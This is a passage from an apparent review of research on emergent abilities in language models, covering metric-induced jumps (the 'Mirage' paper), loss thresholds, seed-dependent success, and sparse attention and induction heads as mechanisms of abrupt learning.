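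The gaps between model sizes also make the list of 137 abilities less impressive. Forty-four of the entries, nearly a third, are abilities in MMLU subjects that first appear in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next smaller model had 7 billion parameters.

LaMDA provides better evidence that the jump is sharp because it came in 13 sizes. On a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at 10^23 FLOP, about five times the compute of the next smaller model.

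Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that scores might rise smoothly if researchers could test every size in between. He replies that researchers still could not predict the rise from the flat scores below the threshold. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some tests from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, he writes, but some abilities cannot be predicted even from a model with half the compute. The small number of model sizes tested is therefore a serious problem for the claim that abilities appear sharply, but much less of a problem for the claim that extrapolating scores fails.

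### Thresholds that smaller models later crossed

Instruction tuning, which had seemed to need 68 billion parameters, soon worked on an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, and people rated its answers above those of much larger models.

The threshold for arithmetic varied with the training text. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, got 8.8 percent of three-digit additions right with no solved examples in the prompt, while the GPT-3 model of similar size got 0.3 percent. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the many equations in GPT-J's training text. They warn that these equations may not make GPT-J better at unfamiliar sums, because it does best on sums that are common in that text.

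Small models can now also benefit from writing out their reasoning. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (*MobileLLM-R1*, 2025) trained a model with 950 million parameters on 4.2 trillion tokens of carefully selected text, using about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. It scored 15.5 on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 for two somewhat larger open models. However, they trained it further to reason in steps, whereas the 2022 threshold was for models that were only shown a few examples in a prompt.

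MMLU is the clearest test because, in *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of the same size on different text. FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline are collections of filtered web pages. Falcon, an earlier open model, is included for comparison.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 27.4 |
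| Trained on FineWeb-Edu | 140 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 26.3 |
| Trained on FineWeb-Edu | 280 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 37.3 |
| Trained on DCLM-Baseline | 140 billion | 5.7 × 10^21 | 38.3 |
| Trained on DCLM-Baseline | 280 billion | 1.1 × 10^22 | 50.8 |

A model trained on the better text with 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP already scored well above chance on MMLU, while GPT-3 still did no better than chance with four times as much compute. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the result, since the score did not fall when Li and colleagues deleted the MMLU questions and answer options they had detected in the training text.

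Comparing model size alone exaggerates how much the scale needed for a given score has fallen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) reports that the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU was PaLM in 2022, with 540 billion parameters, and a model with 3.8 billion in 2024, a 142-fold reduction. But Chinchilla had already scored 67.6 percent in 2022 with 70 billion parameters, which makes the reduction about 18-fold. Small models also make up for some of their size by training on more text.

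These results rule out the idea that exam questions or arithmetic need a fixed amount of compute, a reading that Wei and colleagues had themselves rejected. Performance may still jump within a single training recipe. On FineWeb-Edu, doubling the training text raised the MMLU score from barely above chance to 37.3 percent. There was no large gap in compute that could have hidden a more gradual rise, but the evidence comes from only one run at each length. If thresholds depend this much on the training data, the scales at which older models acquired their abilities are of little use for predicting when a new model will acquire them.

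## The view that the jumps come from the scoring method

Wei and colleagues had considered whether the scoring method caused the jumps, but thought this was "at best an incomplete explanation". If a long answer earns credit only when all of it is right, steady improvement in its parts can look like a sudden new ability. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University turned this idea into a mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argue that in many published examples the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump, while the models' outputs improve gradually.

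They dispute the claim that the changes are sharp and unpredictable. A smooth curve counts against that claim but not against the 2022 definition.

### From a smooth loss to a steep score

The model starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power of model size, with constants c and α:

loss = (c/N)^α

Reversing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability of the right token:

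p = e^(−loss)

As N grows, p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long (L is a length here, not a loss) and earns credit only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of full credit is:

accuracy ≈ p^L

By contrast, a metric that counts mistakes changes roughly linearly with p, because the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). One such metric is token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

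The table shows this calculation for L = 5. The model sizes are illustrative, based on the assumption that α is 0.5 and that p is 0.3 at 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token (nats) | p | All five tokens right | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 11 billion | 0.36 | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 131 billion | 0.11 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

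The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, while exact-match accuracy rises from almost zero to more than half. Raising p by one percentage point adds only 0.04 percentage points to accuracy when p is 0.3, but about 3.3 when p is 0.9. The curve is even steeper for longer answers. With ten tokens, accuracy is 3 percent at p = 0.7 and 35 percent at p = 0.9.

### Scores too low for a test to register

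A test with 100 questions cannot show a score of 0.2 percent, because each right answer adds 1 percentage point. A model matching the table's first row would get all 100 questions wrong about 78 percent of the time, and would then score the same as a model with no ability. The test would need about 1,230 questions to give the first model a 95 percent chance of getting at least one right.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can detect, which is one divided by the number of questions. Poor resolution makes the lower part of a steep curve look like a flat line at zero. Testing too few large models leaves gaps in the upper part, which makes the rise look more abrupt.

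Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found another way to measure small differences in performance. They let a model keep answering the same question until it got it right, up to 100,000 times. Small models that normally score zero had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was Emoji Movie, a standard example of an emergent ability from BIG-Bench. For tasks like this, the curve had a flat part because the usual test couldn't detect such low success rates.

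### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first tested the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered to outside users, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave the models two solved examples and asked them to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit numbers. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

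They then generated more test questions. Every model, including the smallest, scored above chance even on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability that the usual scores did not show. It is weaker evidence that the improvement was smooth, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the second largest, so a jump could have occurred between those two sizes.

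### The BIG-Bench survey

In the second test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo examined whether jumps go with particular tasks or with particular metrics. They calculated an "emergence score" for BIG-Bench results, which divides the total change in performance by the typical step from one model size to the next. The score is high when one step accounts for most of the rise. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In Wei's hand-labelled list, the claimed jumps appeared under four metrics, and over 92 percent of them appeared under either exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

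The researchers point out that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and that the jumps rarely appear under metrics other than these two. Without that comparison, the 92 percent figure could just reflect how many BIG-Bench tasks use the two metrics, whatever causes the jumps.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also tested this explanation on LaMDA, whose outputs were public. On some tasks, LaMDA's scores had jumped under a metric called multiple-choice grade. The jumps disappeared when the paper rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which for a two-way choice is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct option.

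Wei and colleagues had made a similar check and found the opposite. On three tasks with written answers, performance rose sharply at the same scale under every metric that BIG-Bench provided, including several that give partial credit. The *Mirage* paper's appendix offers a partial explanation: two of those metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves produce sharp rises. BLEU combines the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words so that one zero makes the whole score zero. Even a perfect three-word answer scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. This does not explain the jump on the task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, since Wei points out that the cross-entropy loss also bends sharply there.

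Some jumps may be noise. The Stanford researchers count at least 220 tasks in BIG-Bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the researchers put the total at about a million. Anyone who searches that many combinations will find a few sudden rises by chance.

### Jumps made on purpose in vision models

If the metric causes the jumps, a suitable metric should produce them where nobody had seen any. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in image models, so they tried to make such jumps appear through their choice of metric.

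The researchers first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with error below a fixed cutoff, for some cutoffs this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They ran a similar test with transformers that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy rose steadily with model size when each character was scored separately, but it rose abruptly when a model got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

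The cutoff works differently from p^L. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a model that passes when a hidden score exceeds a threshold, so the pass rate can climb steeply while the score rises slowly. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. If the heights of her jumps have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, then as her average rises from 90 to 95, 100, 105 and 110 centimetres, her success rate rises from 2 percent to 16, 50, 84 and 98 percent.

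The vision experiments prove that a metric can create a jump by itself, but they can't show that this happened in any particular language model.

### Are the errors independent?

The formula p^L assumes that a model's errors on different tokens are independent and that every token has the same error rate. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that both assumptions are false but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves like the published ones.

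For a single question, the formula holds even if the tokens aren't independent, as long as p is the geometric mean of the chances of each token, given the correct tokens before it. This is because the chance that a model writes the whole answer is exactly the product of those chances. The formula can fail when p is averaged over questions. Suppose p is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The average is 0.5, for which the formula predicts an accuracy of 3 percent. But the model would get 59 percent of the easy half and almost none of the hard half, or about 30 percent overall. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every token of an answer right or every token wrong, accuracy equals p and exact-match scoring adds no steepness.

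Researchers have since tested the same formula on AI agents, with steps in place of tokens. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), agents carry out chains of tasks through software interfaces. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of the single tasks. If errors were independent, it would have completed about 35 percent of the chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 percent. The result is higher partly because the benchmark skips some intermediate checks when it grades a chain, and partly because a model that handles the early steps of a workflow tends to handle the later ones too.

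The formula can also overestimate accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet among those answering without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have left it at 86 percent. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier ones. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this.

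*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk of error. If so, the exponent depends more on the number of key tokens in an answer than on the answer's length. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". That description also seems to fit p^L for short answers. The formula explains why longer answers are harder, but it can't be relied on to predict how steep a particular curve will be.

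Hu and colleagues found a more direct conflict with the formula, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of model size with a fixed exponent. If some steps of a task improve faster than others, the slow steps come to cause most of the remaining errors, so the exponent should shrink as models grow. Instead, the exponent grew on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that involve picking up unusual patterns from examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models may switch to a better internal method, though they describe their check of this idea as superficial. The tests had only 20 questions per task, and the largest model had 2.4 billion parameters.

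### Does the loss on the task fall smoothly?

A more important assumption is that the loss on the task itself falls smoothly. A smooth average loss doesn't guarantee this, because a single skill barely affects the average. If p for arithmetic jumped, edit distance would jump too.

The average loss also doesn't determine how fast p should rise. In the five-token example, a hundredfold increase in parameters raises accuracy from 0.2 percent to 55 percent if α is 0.5. If α is 0.35, roughly the exponent for parameters in the refitted Chinchilla formula, accuracy reaches 30 percent. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076, it reaches only 1.4 percent. A researcher who knows the average loss still has to measure whether a power law applies to five-digit sums and, if so, with what exponent.

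Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo do not insist on a power law, and they accept that some abilities might appear abruptly because the scaling law itself has a break. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic says in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that jumps remain even under continuous metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report thresholds that remain under such metrics on some tasks in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

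Wei also points to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. A steadily improving p can't produce that pattern, because p^L rises whenever p does. It also can't explain why chain-of-thought prompting lowers the scores of small models and raises those of large ones.

### Jumps on multiple-choice tests

On many multiple-choice tests, the model has to get only one token right, the letter of the correct option. L is then 1, so p^L cannot make the curve steep. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute the steepness to all-or-nothing marking instead. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from 0 to 1, but improves the Brier score only from 0.26 to 0.24.

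A test score is an average over many questions. If models start getting different questions right at different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though the mark on each question changes abruptly. All-or-nothing marking produces a jump in the score only when models start getting many questions right at about the same size, which needs a separate explanation.

The multiple-choice format of some tests may be one reason for the jumps. A model has to know the answer and also link it to the right letter, a skill called symbol binding. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) found that models differ substantially in this skill. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues isolated it by putting the answer in the question, for example by stating that corn is yellow and then asking what colour corn is. Every model could reply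 with the colour, but some did badly when they had to choose its letter from four options. The researchers also narrowed down when one model, Olmo 7B, learned the format during training.

If the larger models in a family learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter and the smaller ones don't, scores on many tests could rise at the same time, even if what the models know changes little. That would be a real change in the models, though a less interesting one than a new ability to reason. The score also depends on how much probability a model gives the wrong options, which Schaeffer and others examined in 2024.

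Resolution is a problem here too, because guessing adds noise. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that guesses scores 25 percent on average, with a standard error of more than 4 points, so a true improvement to 27 percent would be undetectable. Hu and colleagues left multiple-choice tests out of their method for this reason.

### Which metric is the right one?

Even where a softer metric removes the jump, the exact answer may be what people care about. Wei gives the example of 15 + 23, where a user wants 38. Although 37 is closer than −2.591, Wei sees little point in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. For example, if each digit is a token, edit distance treats 376 and 978 as equally close to 378, the correct answer to 100 + 278, although 376 is off by 2 and 978 by 600.

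Miranda answered this kind of objection in a 2024 interview. A school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, he said, and nobody concludes from one mistake that the pupil can't do mathematics. Koyejo likewise told Quanta Magazine that one can ask how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third.

Both positions are reasonable, because partial credit is better for finding out whether a model is improving and exact match is better for deciding whether to trust it with someone's accounts. The difference also matters for dangerous abilities. In an online forum discussion of the paper, one commenter noted that an AI able to design 90 percent of a pathogen might be harmless, while one able to design all of it might be catastrophic. The commenter still saw value in looking for continuous measures that would give some warning.

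In the *Mirage* paper, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds of its own. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and large test sets for anyone who prefers exact match.

### Explaining a jump and predicting one

Schaeffer went further than the paper when he said of artificial general intelligence, in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper says only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have emergent abilities. Its language-model experiments rescored known abilities, which is much easier than forecasting a new one.

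Several critics make this objection. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show a jump, or when. Wei writes that a smooth substitute metric that could predict exact-match scores would be very significant, but that he has seen no substantial evidence of one.

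In the forum discussion, a commenter added that accuracy was a natural choice made before anyone knew the results, while the researchers found edit distance afterwards. A suitable change of scale can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line once its shape is known. A defender of the paper replied that edit distance and the Brier score are ordinary measures that someone could have chosen in advance. The defender also predicted that they would keep showing smooth progress on most benchmarks, a claim that later results could refute.

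Complex tasks are even harder to forecast. Windows on Theory argues that people often can't break a task into simpler parts until someone has solved it. Without knowing the parts, a forecaster can't determine p or L, and so can't calculate p^L.

Some later work has forecast how often models will get answers exactly right. Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict how often a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve a set of programming problems. They predicted 5.987 percent, and the result was 5.990 percent. Their other three predictions by question-level fitting were off by about 2, 3 and 19 percent. The target model was less than twice the size of the largest model used in the fit.

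Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried longer extrapolations on mathematics problems with Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved, using only models trained with less compute than the largest, and then checked its forecasts against the largest model. The forecasts were reliable when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. Even then, the error for a single attempt was around 10 percent of the logarithm, so if the true success rate were 1 percent, a typical forecast might be 0.6 or 1.6 percent. When the fit included only models below that compute threshold, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unstable.

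## The view that some jumps are real and partly random

Some jumps remain even when the score changes gradually with a model's probabilities, so the scoring method doesn't cause all of them. Du and colleagues found tasks on which models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even under such continuous metrics. Other researchers trained the same model many times and found that some runs learn a skill while others never do. Researchers studying the inner workings of models have traced the jumps, at least for simple skills, to how models learn which earlier tokens to use.

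### Plotting scores against loss

Graphs of emergent abilities usually have model size or training compute on the horizontal axis. Du and colleagues used pretraining loss instead, since models with the same compute can have different losses. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and type of network. Three of these models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and were tested about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and trained on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, each with a learning rate schedule that matched the length of its training run.

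The 12 tests covered six kinds of task in both languages: factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems. When the team plotted scores on each test against loss, the results for different model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger one that reached the same loss sooner. When the team plotted the scores against compute, the curves for different sizes separated on most tasks.

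On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. None of the 28 smaller models got clearly above chance on these four.

Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the curves bend at that threshold without jumping. This supports the 2022 claim that new abilities are unpredictable much more than the claim that they appear sharply.

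Du and colleagues think the four tests have a threshold because they are harder than the others. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, since RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. The evidence for a threshold is weaker for the word problems than for the exams, because the team tried continuous metrics only on the exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They marked the word problems by exact match, which can make slow progress look like none.

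### Continuous metrics and the score for guessing

The first continuous metric was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Like accuracy, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The second was the Brier score, for which lower is better, but it improved before the loss reached that threshold.

Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement in the Brier score does not show that models can answer the questions. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model always gives option A a probability of 1. It scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is correct and 1² + 1² = 2 on the rest, so its average is 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Neither model uses the question, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 can come entirely from learning that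 each letter is right equally often. The score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

Du and colleagues make the same objection to the "Mirage" paper, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo removed LaMDA's jumps by switching to the Brier score. If that paper divided the score by the number of options, guessing would score 0.25 on a two-option task, 0.1875 with four options and 0.16 with five. In that case, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks. But Du and colleagues are assuming the division because the published values were so low.

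### From a loss threshold to a size threshold

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with L for the loss and η for the threshold:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, a scaling law gives the loss at each model size, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss. The refitted Chinchilla formula can illustrate this for a loss of 2.2.

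| Parameters | Tokens needed to reach a loss of 2.2 | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 6 billion | 110 billion | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 32 billion | 40 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 |

An ability with this threshold would appear in models of very different sizes, trained with amounts of compute that differ by a factor of more than three. This helps explain why small models trained on a lot of text later acquired abilities that had seemed to need a large model.

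The figure of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokeniser. Their 6-billion-parameter model was still near chance on the four tests after 250 billion tokens, although the Chinchilla formula would put its loss below 2.2 after 110 billion. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared set of texts, with a correction for vocabulary size. That wouldn't cover every case, because instruction tuning can raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K after pretraining.

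Evidence from other models only partly confirms the result. Published figures for LLaMA and Pythia also show scores following loss across model sizes, apart from the early training of the largest LLaMA model. Neither family could be used to test the threshold itself, because the largest Pythia model never gets above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

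### A jump in the middle of one training run

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, found a steeper change on MMLU, this time plotted against training tokens. They scored the benchmark in two ways. In the standard version, the model is given the four options and picks a letter. In the cloze version, it is given only the question, and its answer is the option whose full text it assigns the highest probability.

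They first trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens. By the end, the models averaged 25.9 percent on the standard version, where guessing gets 25 percent, but their average on the cloze version had risen steadily to 37.5 percent. They then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its standard score suddenly jumped, both in accuracy and in the probability it gave the correct option, and overtook its cloze score.

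The most likely explanation is that the model gained knowledge steadily but learned quite suddenly to answer by letter. This may also explain part of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU, but not the one on GSM8K, which is not multiple choice. The change was real, since it appeared under a continuous metric, but it happened in a single run. In another run of the same recipe, it might have come earlier, later or not at all.

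### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured how much such results depend on the random seed. They trained small transformers on two tasks. For addition, they used 200 seeds for each model size. The models trained on numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers with 40, writing their answers backwards with hints about digit positions. For counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds for each model size, with sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test.

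At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with few in between. Runs in the high cluster had learned a method that worked on longer problems, and runs in the low cluster had not. When the researchers drew curves connecting one run at each size, some curves rose steadily and others jumped. A jump appeared where one run came from the low cluster and the next from the high one.

The chance of success changed much more gradually than the most common score. Zhao and colleagues counted an addition run as successful if the network got more than 20 percent of the long sums right. As they made the networks wider or deeper, both the share of successful runs and the average score of those runs mostly rose in small steps. The most common score jumped from low to high once successes outnumbered failures. For example, if successful runs scored 90 percent and failed runs scored 5 percent at every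 size, the most common score would jump from 5 to 90 percent when the share of successful runs passed half, even if that share rose gradually.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The addition models also had a true threshold, but at a small size. No model with fewer than three layers, or with the narrowest network, learned to handle longer sums. Some runs succeeded as soon as the network reached three layers or twice the minimum width, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues call this threshold the minimum capacity for the task. A researcher with one run per size would probably have put it too high.

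Exact-match scoring could have created the two clusters by itself. A run that gets each digit right 99 percent of the time would solve about 67 percent of 40-digit sums, while one at 90 percent would solve about 1 percent. To check, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The addition results still formed two clusters. On the counting task, the low cluster was more spread out, though still visible at the sizes where accuracy had split most clearly.

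On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider, because the chance of a successful run did the same. Among successful runs, accuracy rose throughout. Wei had argued that a steadily improving probability per token can't explain U-shaped curves like this. A changing chance of success can explain them, although nobody has shown that it does so for the language models he had in mind.

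### The same test on language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with different random values each time.

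When 5 percent of the mixture was MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10 percent they split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other scoring 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better. The larger model already did so at 10 percent.

The two clusters at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The training loss showed only one smooth peak across the same 80 models, so a developer who looked only at that loss would have seen no sign of the split.

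The experiment is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning than the name MMLU might suggest. Guessing would score 25 percent, so a score near zero means that the model failed to produce a valid letter. Much of the split was therefore between models that had relearned the answer format and models that had not. The resets also left most of each model's earlier training in place, so the runs were much more alike than 80 models trained from scratch would be. The comparison of sizes isn't quite fair either, because the larger model went through its mixture five times and the smaller one only twice.

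A grammar experiment avoids some of these problems, since Zhao and colleagues trained the models from scratch. The task was to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will sleep", English requires moving the main verb's auxiliary, which gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. With one mixture of training sentences, the scores of three-layer models clustered around 70 percent. With six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 percent, but some consistently applied the crude rule and scored zero.

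### Why learning can be abrupt

A transformer relates tokens to one another through components called attention heads. For each token, a head gives every earlier token a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from it. These weights form the head's attention pattern. At the start of training, the weights are spread almost evenly, but many skills need a sparse pattern, in which a head puts most of its weight on one or two relevant tokens.

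In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically why this can lead to a long plateau and then a sudden improvement. In their simplest model, one token in a sequence of length T determines the answer. The model has to learn where that token is and how to calculate the answer from it. At first the token gets only 1/T of the attention, so the calculation improves very slowly, and the attention can't improve until the calculation has begun to work. Once both have improved a little, better attention gives the calculation a clearer signal, a better calculation helps the model learn where to attend, and the loss falls quickly.

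The plateau's length is predictable in this model. It grows roughly in proportion to sequence length, and repeating the relevant token n times within the sequence makes it about n times shorter. In a more realistic two-layer transformer, the plateau grew as the 0.8 power of sequence length, so doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 74 percent longer.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tested the role of attention by changing it. They trained one-layer transformers to add each number in a list to the one before it. The loss plateaued at a high level and then dropped suddenly, but the share of attention on the right positions began to rise during the plateau. Multiplying the attention on those positions by ten shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. The plateau almost disappeared when a new run started with the attention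 parameters from a trained model. Starting with the trained model's other main parts did not help.

In these experiments the loss itself drops abruptly, so the jump can't come from a discontinuous metric. But the experiments track loss over training time, and a jump during training doesn't have to produce one between finished models of different sizes.

Language models go through at least one change of this kind. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers at Anthropic, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They focused on induction heads, which continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier in a passage and A appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The first passes information about each token to the next token, and the second uses it to find what followed A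 last time.

In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. At the start, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th, and by the end it was about 0.4 nats lower. The change caused a visible bump in the average loss, though most abrupt gains in a single skill are too small to see there.

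When Olsson and colleagues changed the network so that a single layer could form induction heads, one-layer models made the same improvement and deeper models made it earlier. Removing the heads from small models took away much of the ability. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational, and they warned that the correlations could have other explanations.

### Bringing out a skill before it appears

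In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected random success with abrupt learning in ordinary language models. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds of each. In one task, the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 9, then repeated the list up to 8, and the model had to predict the final 9. The researchers looked for the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right token the highest probability.

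Whether a smaller model learned to repeat the list depended on its seed, and some never did. All ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Among the models that succeeded, the skill appeared at quite different times, but on average earlier in larger models. The probability of the right token stayed very low until the skill appeared, then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 training steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That is less than 1 percent of a full run, but the change could still have been gradual between checkpoints.

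To find the cause, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They ran the prompt through the later model and recorded every head's attention pattern. Then they ran it through the earlier model, replacing one head's pattern at a time, to see which replacements raised the probability of the right answer most. Replacing the patterns of the top 16 heads together closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already do most of what the task needed if it attended to the right tokens.

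To repeat the list, a model needed two heads, one that attended to the previous token and another that found the item to copy. The method also worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence received something. On the last task, models trained from most seeds still lacked the skill at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters).

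This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between attention and performance, but it has limits. Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads because they helped on the prompt being tested, so some improvement was expected. The replacement also made the skill appear only one checkpoint earlier. And the researchers tested one prompt at a time because the same skill appeared at different times on different prompts, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. The important heads did overlap between prompts. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts shared about 23 percent of the heads that mattered for either, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance.

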